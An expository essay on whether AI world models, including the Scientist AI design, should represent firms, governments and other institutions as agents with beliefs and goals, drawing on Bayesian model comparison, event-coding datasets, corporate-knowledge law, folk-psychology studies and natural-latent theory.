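# Institutions as Agents in World Models of Documents and Events

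## What it means to posit an institution as an agent

To posit an institution as an agent is to explain what a firm, court, party or state does by giving the institution itself beliefs and goals, in addition to those of the people in it. The practice is well established in the social sciences. The philosopher Christian List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that economists apply standard rational-actor models to firms, and that one school of international relations applies them to states, treating the Cold War, for example, as a game between two strategic players. Builders of AI systems must now decide whether to do the same. A system meant to explain news reports, court records and company filings needs some account of what the names in them refer to, and an institution with its own goals is only one possibility.

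An ordinary business news story might contain this invented sentence, "Norvane Cement on Monday denied fixing prices with its rivals and raised its own prices by 6 per cent." Readers understand it easily, though it mentions none of the people who acted. A press officer sent out a statement that a lawyer had probably checked, and somebody in a sales department changed a price list. The reporter replaced them with the company's name. Norvane is here a collective actor, meaning an organised body (a firm, court, party or state) or a looser one (a movement) to which people attribute acts as they would to one actor. The term describes a way of talking and does not yet commit anyone to the view that Norvane believes or wants something.

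The two halves of the sentence are also different kinds of evidence. The denial is a communication act, a record that a given source said something in a given context, whether or not it is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that even when a statement is false, it is true that somebody made it. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but Ptolemy did write that it does. Similarly, the news is good evidence for "Norvane denied it" but almost no evidence for "Norvane did not do it", since a guilty firm and an innocent one would both be likely to issue the denial. The price rise seems better supported, but a reader who knows of it only from the newspaper is also relying on a communication act, this time the newspaper's. Careful attribution does not solve the problem of institutions either. One of the paper's examples of a properly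 attributed claim is a calculation by an engineering team in its report, and a team is already a collective actor.

### What a world model has to supply

A system's world model is its set of hypotheses about what exists and what causes what, which it uses to explain and predict observations. The text doesn't directly show much of what matters in the Norvane story, such as whether its managers met their competitors or what cement costs to make this year. These are latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly and that a model posits because they explain what people do observe. A model assumes more when it posits a latent agent, which is a latent variable, or a group of them, that represents something with beliefs and goals whose choices explain the data. For Norvane, the group might include how likely the company thinks a conviction is and how much it values this year's profit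 relative to its market share.

Most definitions of a world model focus on physical objects. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that this is too narrow for any system meant to foresee the consequences of AI, because those consequences affect the human social world as much as the physical one.

The point bears directly on Scientist AI, a design from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a system that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain a set of observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to calculate the probability of a candidate answer to a question. The team holds that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent.

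*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which the question-answering part is called the Predictor. It takes a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. It can do this in one step, or it can use an Explainer, a component that proposes relevant latent statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. If a user asks whether Norvane will raise prices again before June, the Explainer might propose "Norvane's managers expect the investigation to collapse" or "Norvane wants to recover its costs before the summer". The first statement attributes a mental state to some managers, and the second to the company.

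Worden notes that the 2025 proposal does not explicitly define the scope of its world model, but he believes Bengio means it to cover the social world. The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues supports his reading. They want a model of the mechanisms behind everything observable, including human behaviour, and one of their sample questions is whether a policy would cut carbon emissions. The answer surely depends on what firms do. The design is still in progress, and for the step that turns raw sources into attributed records, Bengio and colleagues give requirements but not a finished algorithm.

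### How evidence and simplicity decide between theories

Bengio and colleagues want the system to weigh its theories by Bayes's rule. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of the theory given the data. It is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood, P(D | T), is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. The prior, P(T), is the theory's probability before any data, and in this scheme it measures simplicity. It falls exponentially with the theory's description length, the number of bits needed to write the theory down in some chosen language. It is usually proportional to 2 to the power of minus the description length, so each extra bit halves the prior.

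A small example shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose the hypothesis that Norvane pursues profit takes ten more bits to state than the hypothesis that its prices move up and down at random. The profit hypothesis then starts out 1,024 times less probable. Suppose also that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each price movement that occurs, while the random hypothesis assigns 0.5. Each movement then multiplies the odds of the profit hypothesis by 1.6. After ten movements, the odds have grown by a factor of about 110, and the random hypothesis is still about nine times more probable. After twenty, they have grown by a factor of about 12,000, and the profit hypothesis is about twelve times more probable.

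Worden describes the same bookkeeping as a balance sheet in bits, which weighs the bits needed to state a theory against the bits of data it explains. He doubts that social theories do well by this measure. Established physical theories explain a lot of data with a few assumptions, whereas theories of human behaviour have fuzzy limits, allow a broad range of outcomes and seldom rest on a few concise assumptions. A hypothesis about a company's goals will therefore tend to need a lot of data before it explains more bits than it takes to state.

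The choice of language matters here too. In a language with a term for "agent with goals", describing Norvane as an agent takes only that term, a name and a goal. In a language with terms only for individual people and their interactions, the same hypothesis could take pages. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not settle it. A long enough record will outweigh any fixed difference in description length, but many institutional records are short, since a cement company, for example, rarely faces a price-fixing investigation.

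The system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighting each by its posterior probability, so it doesn't have to choose a single theory. Bengio and colleagues value this for safety reasons. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that committed to the other would miss the risk.

### Three explanations of the same sentence

A unitary-actor model gives the institution one set of beliefs and goals. On this account, Norvane wants profit, believes that its customers will bear another 6 per cent, and believes that the investigators have little to go on. The model links the denial and the price rise because both come from this one set of beliefs and goals. If Norvane had taken the investigation seriously, it might have held its prices down until the investigators left. This short explanation has implications well beyond Monday's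 news.

A member model gives beliefs and goals only to individual people and derives the institution's acts from those beliefs and goals and the institution's rules. Perhaps the general counsel drafted the denial to limit the company's liability, the sales director wanted the increase because her bonus depends on revenue, and the chief executive approved both. The model also needs a decision rule, the procedure that turns members' inputs into the institution's act, which might be a majority vote or, as here, a chief executive's order. A member model takes more bits to state than the unitary-actor model, and the newspaper provides very little of the information it needs, since the reporter named none of these people. But it can explain events that the unitary-actor model cannot easily explain, such as a change in pricing that follows a change of sales director.

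A routine model explains an institution's behavior by standing procedures and habits, and nobody in the model pursues a goal when acting. For example, the press office answers every accusation with the same two paragraphs, and the pricing office adds the year's rise in fuel costs to the price list every January. Someone may have designed these procedures for good reasons long ago, but nobody acts on those reasons now.

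Monday's sentence cannot distinguish the three models, because each makes it fairly probable. Other observations could, such as how Norvane responds if demand for cement collapses in December. The unitary-actor model predicts that Norvane will probably drop the increase, and the routine model predicts that it will go ahead as usual. Under the member model, the outcome depends on the sales director's bonus and on whether the chief executive overrules her.

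An analyst can explain different parts of a company's behaviour in different ways. Norvane's denial may be purely routine while its price rise is deliberate, or its chief executive may make a deliberate decision based on a forecast that a routine produced. A mixed explanation like this is a single hypothesis, and each part adds to its description length. It differs from the averaging described above, which expresses uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct. A forecaster can assign 60 per cent probability to routine pricing and 40 per cent to a unitary actor without believing that 60 per cent of Norvane's behaviour is routine.

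### Agency without consciousness

Saying that a cement company has beliefs is sometimes only a metaphor. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test for when it is more than that. To take the intentional stance towards something is to interpret it as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals, and to predict its behaviour on that basis. This works for a person or a complex animal, but it gains nothing for a volcano, which is easier to predict from physical laws and mechanisms. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way, in the words that List quotes from him, is an intentional system. The test depends only on how well the interpretation predicts behaviour, not on whether the system has inner experience.

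On List's definition, an intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs. A desire may be no more than a ranking of possible states of the world, or an assignment of utilities to them (List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). At Norvane, sales forecasts and legal opinions might serve as representations, budget targets as motivations, and control of the price list as the capacity to act. These count only if they guide what the company does, so a target that nobody consults when setting prices is not a goal in this sense.

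The conditions do not include feeling or awareness. List thinks that different kinds of hardware can realise agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in organised groups. He treats consciousness as a separate matter that bears on how strong an entity's moral status might be.

List's account excludes some collectives. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one would not help explain anything. Workers on strike do not become an agent merely by acting together; List holds that the agency stays with the individuals, even if they share intentions. So when a newspaper reports that "the strikers demanded" something, it names a collective actor that need not be an agent. An organised body can still be an agent despite internal disagreement. For example, a company with a divided board can be an agent as long as observers still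 need to treat it as one to explain what it does overall.

### Representation, usefulness and reality

A model represents Norvane as an agent if it contains variables that function as Norvane's beliefs and goals. Fluent sentences such as "Norvane hopes to reassure investors" do not show that it does, because a language model can reproduce the phrasing of business news without such variables. To test whether the variables help prediction, one can compare the model's forecasts with those of member and routine models. Whether Norvane really is an agent is a separate question about Norvane itself.

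The answers can differ. Worden warns that people instinctively attribute minds to anything that can converse with them, and he thinks they are wrong to do so with chatbots, which strictly contain nothing but digital electronics. Phrases like "we believe" and "we regret" invite a similar reading of company statements, so a world model could end up including an institutional agent only because of how documents are phrased. But Worden's reason for dismissing the chatbot's beliefs is weaker than his warning. List replies to arguments of this type that a correct low-level description does not make a high-level one incorrect, since people are biophysical systems and still vote and keep promises for reasons. By the same logic, describing Norvane as only people following rules neither refutes nor establishes its agency.

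On Dennett's criterion, predictive success settles whether something is an agent. List treats it only as evidence, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He thinks the evidence is stronger when the agent is indispensable to the explanation than when it is merely convenient. Other philosophers dispute that groups are agents in their own right, but the distinction between indispensable and convenient is useful whether or not they are correct. Suppose the unitary-actor model of Norvane predicts better than the routine model, but a member model then predicts just as well as the unitary-actor model. The company's goals may still be a useful summary for someone who has only newspapers to go on, but the case for thinking that they exist over and above its managers' goals is much weaker.

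## How documents and event records name institutions as actors

Anyone who models an institution from documents works with material that other people have already simplified. In an invented example, Russian inspectors find pests in a shipment of Turkish fruit, officials in two ministries disagree about what to do, and a deputy minister decides on a warning, which a press officer reads out on Friday. A reporter writes, "Moscow on Friday threatened to halt imports of Turkish fruit." A program that builds a database from the news then stores a row with the Russian government as the source, a threat as the action and Turkey as the target.

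The reporter leaves out the inspectors, the disagreement and the person who decided. The program then drops most of what the threat was about, although some databases keep a label for the context. The resulting row looks like a move in a game between two states, and it would look the same if the Russian president had planned the threat for months.

### "Moscow" and the problem of metonymy

The reporter's "Moscow" is a metonym, a word that stands for something closely connected with its usual meaning. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, gives the example "Washington said that", where "Washington" means representatives of the US government. This usage is common. Zhang (2015), in *Exploring Metaphorical Senses and Word Representations for Identifying Metonyms*, cites a count of German newspapers in which 17 per cent of place names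 were metonymic. Not all of these stand for governments, because sports reports often use a city's name to mean its team.

The basic task for software is to label a marked name in a sentence as literal or metonymic. Zhang's program labelled 86.45 per cent of place names correctly on data from SemEval 2007, a public competition for language software. A program that called every name literal would already get about 80 per cent right, because only about 20 per cent of the place names are metonymic.

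*Target Word Masking for Location Metonymy Resolution* (2020) tests a different method, which hides the name so that the model must classify it from the surrounding words. Something that threatens to halt imports is probably a government, whatever its name. Some of the remaining errors are debatable, because in a sentence about aid from Malaysia to Kosovo, for example, "Malaysia" could be the country or its government. One dataset also labels a place name that stands for a government as literal, while another labels it as metonymic. Both choices are defensible, because "Malaysia" can ordinarily mean a state as well as a territory, but a model learns whichever convention its annotators chose.

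Common nouns cause similar trouble. *ConMeC* (2025) has a language model answer a list of questions, such as what category a word belongs to and whether it refers to the people of a place. In one answer, the model interpreted "metropolis" as a large, Yiddish-speaking city rather than its people, although only people can speak Yiddish.

Even a program that made no mistakes would only replace "Moscow" with "the Russian government", which is another collective actor, because nothing in the sentence identifies the deputy minister. For many users that is enough. Zhang is partly interested in maps and geographical search, where the software only has to know that "Moscow" does not refer to a location here.

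### Coding a sentence as an event

Event coding turns news text into records of who did what to whom. Political scientists have kept such records since the 1970s, and most modern databases have used the CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) scheme. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) explains that CAMEO has 20 top-level categories, such as "Make Statement" and "Protest", divided into more than 200 event types. Lists of verb phrases define each type, and lists of noun phrases identify the actors. Two of the best-known databases, ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), use CAMEO.

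POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, uses a simpler scheme called PLOVER. *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (2023) counts 16 main categories in PLOVER, but *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) counts 18.

*Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (2023) describes the five steps taken by the program behind POLECAT. The program identifies the type of event, then the context, and then the words that name those involved. Next it matches each name to a unique identifier, so that different names for the same actor share one identifier. Finally, it sorts the actors into categories. Mistakes at any step carry through to the finished row. If each step were right 90 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, only about 59 per cent of rows would be entirely correct.

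*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) shows how PLOVER treats a single sentence, in which a man named Salaheddine Sidhoum announces a hunger strike against abuses by Algerian security forces. The source is Sidhoum and the target is the security forces. The label for what passes between them has three levels of detail:

| Level | He announces the strike | He stages the strike |
|---|---|---|
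| Two classes | Conflict | Conflict |
| Four classes | Verbal conflict | Material conflict |
| Main category | THREATEN | PROTEST |

The man, the grievance and the target are the same in both columns, and only the verb changes, from promising an action to carrying it out. A coder who misses this difference records a protest that has not happened. PLOVER's codebook also suggests marking events as historical, future, hypothetical or negated.

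In this test, the researchers give the model the source and target, and it only has to choose the relation. The model's score therefore does not depend on whether "Algerian security forces" acted as one body or a few officers acted on their own.

Coding can also remove people whom the text names. In the example from *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge*, Barack Obama does something that concerns Israel, and the record lists the US government as the source. This is reasonable, since a president usually acts for his government. But the coded rows no longer identify the members, so an analyst who has only those rows cannot compare a unitary-actor model of the United States with a member model. When statistical models fitted to event databases treat states as single players, they partly reproduce the coders' decision.

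Preparing the data for forecasting can narrow it further. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* uses POLECAT records from January 2018 to July 2024 but removes every record with no actor, or with one actor and no recipient. Its method needs both sides of an interaction, and the filter reduces noise. The filter would also remove a cabinet reshuffle recorded without a recipient, which is the kind of event a member model would use to explain a change in policy.

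### Documents with an institution as their author

The reporter in the fruit story could have named the deputy minister, but some documents have no individual to name because the institution is officially the author. Norvane's annual report might state that "the Company believes the claims against it are without merit". Lawyers, accountants and managers would each have written or revised parts of the report. In the United States, an officer signs a listed company's annual filing on its behalf, as do its senior executives and most of its directors in their own capacities. These signatures show who is answerable for the report, not who holds the belief. The statement is the company's, and investors who relied on it can sue the company if it was false.

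Courts and political parties also publish documents in their own names. American appeals courts issue some opinions *per curiam*, meaning "by the court", without naming the judge who wrote them. A committee usually drafts a party's platform, which becomes official when delegates vote for it. Delegates can vote for a platform while disliking parts of it, so the final text may contain a set of positions that no delegate holds in full.

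This is different from metonymy. Finding out which official made the threat against Turkey corrects the reporter's shorthand, but finding out which lawyer drafted Norvane's sentence only explains how it came to be written, and does not make the lawyer its author in the legal sense. A world model therefore needs to represent institutions as authors, even if it gives beliefs only to people. The entry for such an author could contain only a name, the rules about who may publish in that name, and a list of past statements, none of which is a belief or a goal.

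### Pooling what employees know

American criminal law sometimes goes further and attributes knowledge to a company. The best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a federal appeals court opinion. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank did not report the withdrawals until 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers who stood trial with it.

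The offence required knowledge of the reporting duty. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew within the scope of the job. She added that the bank's knowledge was also the sum of what all its employees knew, a rule called the collective-knowledge doctrine. If employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

The bank objected that it could now be convicted merely for having poor internal communications. Judge Bownes replied that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, and that a company should not escape liability because no single employee had combined that knowledge. He called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". He wrote that a corporation's acts are simply the acts of its employees on the job, and he treated its knowledge the same way, so his reasoning does not rely on a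 corporate mind.

The doctrine applied to only part of the case, because the offence also had to be wilful and the jury could not find wilfulness by adding together innocent states of mind. It had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was also evidence that individual employees had all the necessary knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The conviction is therefore not a clear example of a bank knowing something that none of its employees knew.

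Later courts have limited the doctrine. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government. The trial judge had let the jury establish the contractor's guilty knowledge by combining what different employees knew, and the appeals court held that the Act did not permit this.

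Pooled knowledge is often the wrong kind of knowledge for a world model to attribute to an institution. Suppose A, B and C each know one part of the rule and never talk to each other. Under the 1987 instruction, the bank knows the rule, but it won't file a report, because nobody who handles the withdrawals understands that one is due. A forecaster who assumed the bank believed the full rule would wrongly predict that it files one. List's condition that an agent's beliefs must guide its actions is the better test here. The law pools knowledge for a different purpose, to give companies a reason to make A, B and C talk to each other.

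### Which mental states people ascribe to companies

In ordinary speech, people readily attribute some mental states to companies and resist attributing others. The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 study by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, who asked people to rate ten sentences about an Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences attributed states such as beliefs and intentions (for example, that Acme wanted to change its corporate image), and their average ratings ranged from 5.2 to 6.6. The other five attributed experiences such as joy or excruciating pain, and their averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7.

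Knobe concluded in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* that people apply some psychological concepts to corporations without thinking that corporations have subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. He also described other psychologists' work, in which people's judgements about Google followed the same pattern as their judgements about God.

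Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the ten-sentence study with 51 students and found a similar divide. The sentences about beliefs and intentions averaged between 5.6 and 6.5, and those about experiences between 1.6 and 4.0. But they doubt Knobe and Prinz's explanation. People may think a company cannot be joyful simply because it cannot smile or laugh. To explore this, they asked another 22 students to rate sentences about behaviour. Sentences in which Acme sued a rival or built a factory averaged between 6.2 and 6.7, while sentences in which it ate a burrito or had insomnia averaged between 1.2 and 2.0. "Acme is getting depressed" may sound odd because depressed people sleep badly and get headaches, which companies don't do.

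Knobe and Prinz had another result that seemed to avoid this problem. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" only 2.8, so the word "feeling" appeared to make the difference. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence mentions what the regret is about. When they moved that phrase to the other sentence, "is feeling regret about its recent decision" averaged 3.9 and plain "regrets" averaged 3.2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their version is also flawed, because "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a complete sentence and would probably get a low rating whatever people think about companies.

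Another study used a better-matched pair of sentences. Forty-eight students read about a stockbroker who defined depression as a drop in activity after a setback, which gives time to reflect on mistakes. The stockbroker said that Acme was in that state. "Acme Corporation is depressed" averaged 4.1, and "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" averaged 4.0. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but its results don't support the idea that "feeling" marks a boundary.

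The teams' dispute is about experience. Both found that people are comfortable with sentences in which a company believes, wants, knows or intends something, and a latent agent must have these states. But the ratings measure only how natural a sentence sounds. Someone can give "Acme wants to change its corporate image" a 7 and still regard it as shorthand for what Acme's managers want, so the studies are better evidence of what people will write about companies than of what companies are.

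### How Scientist AI would record institutional statements

Contextualization turns raw sources into records before the Scientist AI Predictor trains on them. Bengio and colleagues allow two types of record. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act by default, with a named agent and the source, venue and time attached. The system can use these details to give more weight to reliable sources.

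The definition does not specify what can count as a named agent. One of the paper's examples attributes a claim about the Earth's motion to the "Flat Earth Society FAQ" and names no individual author, so the source field can evidently hold an institution's document. But neither the definition nor the accompanying remarks cover institutional authors, so there is no rule for attributing an annual report that lawyers draft, directors sign and a company issues, or for deciding whether "Moscow said" attributes a statement to a city, a government or a press officer.

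The choice would affect what the system learns about reliability. If it files all of Norvane's denials under "Norvane", it can learn how often the company's denials turn out to be true, even as press officers change. If it files them under the press officers, it has to start again with each new one, but it can learn that one of them is unusually frank. A record could include both names, so that the system could learn from the data which matters more.

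Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must also include the truth of that claim among the latent statements it proposes. For the Flat Earth Society, the system therefore evaluates whether the Earth moves as the FAQ states, and presumably concludes that it does not. But when Norvane's report states that "the Company believes the claims are without merit", one of the asserted claims is about the company's own belief. Read literally, the requirement makes this belief a latent statement to which the Predictor must assign a probability, so the phrasing of a document could put an institutional belief into the world model, at least as a hypothesis.

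The system can consider a hypothesis without accepting it. Bengio and colleagues class agents' beliefs and intentions as unobservable, so the system can at best infer how probable they are. They also want it to remain uncertain when a statement's meaning is unclear, as it surely is when a company "believes" something. The Predictor could explain the sentence in Norvane's report mainly by the lawyers' advice and the usual wording of such reports, and remain uncertain whether the company believed anything.

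Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor would retain the information needed to predict the next word of a text, as ordinary language models do. That would still include information about how people write about institutions, such as that reporters use "Moscow" to mean a government, and that news reports describe companies as regretting things but not as having insomnia. A model could represent these regularities with variables for reporters, lawyers and the conventions they follow. The regularities do not show that the model needs Norvane's beliefs and goals to predict what the company will charge. A test of that would have to use price lists, because press releases could attribute beliefs and goals to the company whether or not the model needed them to predict its prices.

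## When one variable for the institution predicts better than one for each member

People who speak for the same institution tend to make the same claims. When Norvane raises its prices and blames the cost of fuel, a plant manager in one town and a sales director in another will probably both blame fuel, even if they have never met. Head office may have sent them the same note, or one press officer may have edited both their remarks. Norvane may also tend to promote people who defend its prices. Or fuel may really have become more expensive, which anyone in the cement trade would know.

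In each case, one thing affects both speakers. A world model can represent it as a shared latent variable that influences every document. A model that infers the variable's value from the first few documents can predict the rest, including those by employees it has no data on. A model with only a separate variable for each person has to treat their agreement as a coincidence.

Using a shared variable requires far fewer assumptions than using a latent agent. The variable could be a single number, such as the proportion of statements that support the company's position, without any beliefs or goals. If adding such a number for the institution doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to give the institution beliefs and goals as well.

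### Fifty spokespeople

Suppose fifty Norvane employees each make four public statements about the price rise, and an analyst notes whether each statement supports the company's explanation. Of the 200 statements, 180 support it. Thirty-two employees support it all four times, sixteen do so three times, and two do so twice.

The analyst compares two simple models. In the first, a single rate, the probability that a statement supports the company, applies to everyone. In the second, a bare version of a member model, each person has a separate rate. The analyst does not know the rates and gives each a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable before seeing the statements.

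Comparing the models at their best-fitting rates would be unfair, because fifty adjustable rates can always fit at least as well as one. The marginal likelihood avoids this problem. It is the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its unknown parameters. For data D and a model M with parameters θ,

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

The average includes all the settings of the parameters that fit badly, and a model with needless parameters has many of those.

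For a single rate r, and n statements of which k support the company, the integral has a simple solution:

∫₀¹ rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dr = 1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k supporting statements can occur among n. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a paper on when different models must share a concept, uses the same mathematics for a coin of unknown bias. Under a uniform prior on the bias, every number of heads from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). Dividing this by C(n, k) gives the probability of any one order with k heads.

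The negative logarithm to base 2 turns each probability into a cost in bits, so a lower figure is better:

One shared rate: log₂[201 × C(200, 180)] ≈ 98 bits

Fifty separate rates: 32 log₂ 5 + 16 log₂ 20 + 2 log₂ 30 ≈ 153 bits

The shared rate takes 55 fewer bits to encode the data than separate rates do, so it assigns the data a probability about 4 × 10¹⁶ times higher. For comparison, a model that treated every statement as a fair coin toss would need exactly 200 bits. The description length of the two hypotheses hardly affects the result, since "everyone has the same rate" and "everyone has a separate rate" take about equally long to state.

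The model with one shared rate gains its advantage when somebody new speaks. Under a uniform prior, after k supporting statements out of n, the probability that the next one supports the company is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If each employee has a separate rate, n is 0 when an employee first speaks, so the probability that the first statement supports the company is 1/2. For an employee who supports the company four times, the successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which multiply to 1/5. With a shared rate, the probability for the fiftieth employee's first statement is about 9/10, because the estimate already includes 196 statements by colleagues.

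Now suppose that 25 employees support the company every time and 25 oppose it every time:

One shared rate: log₂[201 × C(200, 100)] ≈ 203.5 bits

Fifty separate rates: 50 log₂ 5 ≈ 116 bits

The member model does better by about 87 bits. The shared-rate model does slightly worse than the coin. It correctly estimates that half of all statements support the company, but this does not help predict any of them. After only one statement from each person, the member model's predictions for that person's other three shift in the right direction.

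### Members who vary around an average

Few real institutions are as uniform as the first example or as divided as the second. A hierarchical model allows for this by letting members' rates vary around an institutional average. In a common version, the probability that a person's next statement supports the company is

(s × m + k) / (s + n)

where k of that person's n earlier statements supported it, m is the institutional average, and s sets how much weight the average carries. The average counts for as much as s earlier statements by the same person. If s is very large, individual records hardly matter and everyone has the same rate. If m is 1/2 and s is 2, the formula becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the model with fifty separate rates. Both earlier models are therefore special cases of this one.

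The analyst doesn't know m or s in advance. She could consider 19 values of m, from 5 to 95 per cent in steps of five, and five values of s (0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000), and treat all 95 combinations as equally probable. Averaging over them takes at most log₂ 95 (about 6.6) more bits than knowing the best combination from the start. The table adds a third set of records, in which most employees follow the line but five never do.

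| Records of the fifty employees | One shared rate | Fifty separate rates | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 support 4 times, 16 support 3 times, 2 support twice | 98 bits | 153 bits | at most 101 bits |
| 35 support 4 times, 10 support 3 times, 5 never support | 126 bits | 136 bits | at most 97 bits |
| 25 support 4 times, 25 never support | 203.5 bits | 116 bits | at most 63 bits |

In the first row, the employees differ no more than expected by chance, so modelling their differences doesn't improve prediction and may make it worse by a few bits. The hierarchical model is clearly better in the second row. With m at 85 per cent and s at 1, it gives a new employee an 85 per cent chance of supporting the company in a first statement. If the employee doesn't, the chance for the next statement falls to 42.5 per cent. The shared-rate model would still put it at about 85 per cent after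 three unsupportive statements.

In the third row, the hierarchical model predicts best because it learns, through a very small s, that each person at this company is consistent, whichever side they take. The average of 50 per cent still doesn't help predict which side that is. A hierarchical model can therefore predict best even when a company has no common line, so the analyst has to check m and s to find out whether there is one.

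### Testing a policy as a natural latent

A good score shows that a variable is useful within one analyst's model. Another analyst might explain the same statements with quite different variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one person's latent variable must be present, at least implicitly, in everyone else's model. They divide the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ "natural" if it meets two conditions:

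- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Someone can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once they know it, the detailed state of one portion tells them nothing more about a distant one.

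When a variable meets both conditions, a theorem about translation applies. Suppose Alice's variable is natural, and Bob makes the same predictions with a different variable that also makes the parts independent. Then anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can calculate Alice's, because his must contain everything the parts have in common, and that includes hers, since either part determines it. At Norvane, Bob might model only the employees and the notes and conversations that connect them, and never mention a company policy. If the policy is natural, he could still calculate it from his model, so it would be a summary of the member model rather than an alternative to it.

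To test Norvane's policy, the analyst first has to choose the parts. A single employee's four statements reveal too little about the shared rate. Even if all four support the company, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the rate is below 55 per cent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion essay, makes the same point with coins. Three flips of a biased coin have no natural latent, since no single flip reveals the bias, but two sets of 500 flips do. The analyst could similarly divide the employees at random into two groups of 25. In the first example, each group's 100 statements would usually give the shared rate to within about six percentage points.

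We can then expect redundancy to hold only approximately. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two copies of a random bit, where the second copy has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The copies still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but there is no longer any informative variable that can be worked out with certainty from each copy alone. Similarly, one careless spokesperson could make it impossible to work out a company's policy with certainty from each spokesperson's statements alone.

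The quality of the approximation depends on how finely the analyst defines the policy. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) examines two long runs of rolls of one biased die. However long the runs are, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling a sample halves the variance of the estimate. A cruder variable gives a better approximation. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen 1,000 flips of a coin has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether most of another 1,000 flips of it were heads, and that uncertainty comes mostly from coins that are nearly fair. "Most statements support the price rise" is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than "90 per cent of statements support the price rise".

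The mediation condition is often harder to satisfy. Employees who share an office may copy each other, and everyone who speaks on the day of a fuel strike may mention the strike, regardless of the institution's policy. The analyst can put close colleagues in the same group and compare only statements from the same week. The essay permits both, since it allows for parts that avoid local interactions and for background information such as a date.

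A variable can pass both tests without being a policy. The essay also applies the conditions to the general properties of dogs. Any large random set of dogs reveals these properties, and once they are known, one set provides little further information about another. The properties pass both tests, although they are not a policy that dogs have adopted. At the divided company, the fact that about half the staff support the price rise passes in roughly the same way, although the company has no common line.

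The essay's discussion of laws is closer to the case of an institution. Many police officers and courts apply the same laws, so an observer can learn the laws from any large group of them. Changing the laws would require many people to behave differently, so an observer cannot change them by describing the officers differently. A policy that fifty employees follow is a fact about the world in the same sense. However, the essay sets mediation aside for laws, so it supports only half of the comparison.

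### Chemistry, physics and the cost of computing

So far, the advantage of a shared variable has come from limited data. With a thousand statements from each employee instead of four, a member model could easily learn each person's rate. In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues give a reason for coarser theories that applies even when data are plentiful.

Their system has to estimate how probable the data are under each theory by summing over everything the theory leaves unobserved. An exact sum is usually impossible, so a neural network approximates it. A very detailed theory tends to give high probability to only a few configurations of the observations, and a system with limited computing power may fail to find them. It then underestimates the likelihood of the data under that theory, which lowers the theory's posterior probability even if the theory is true.

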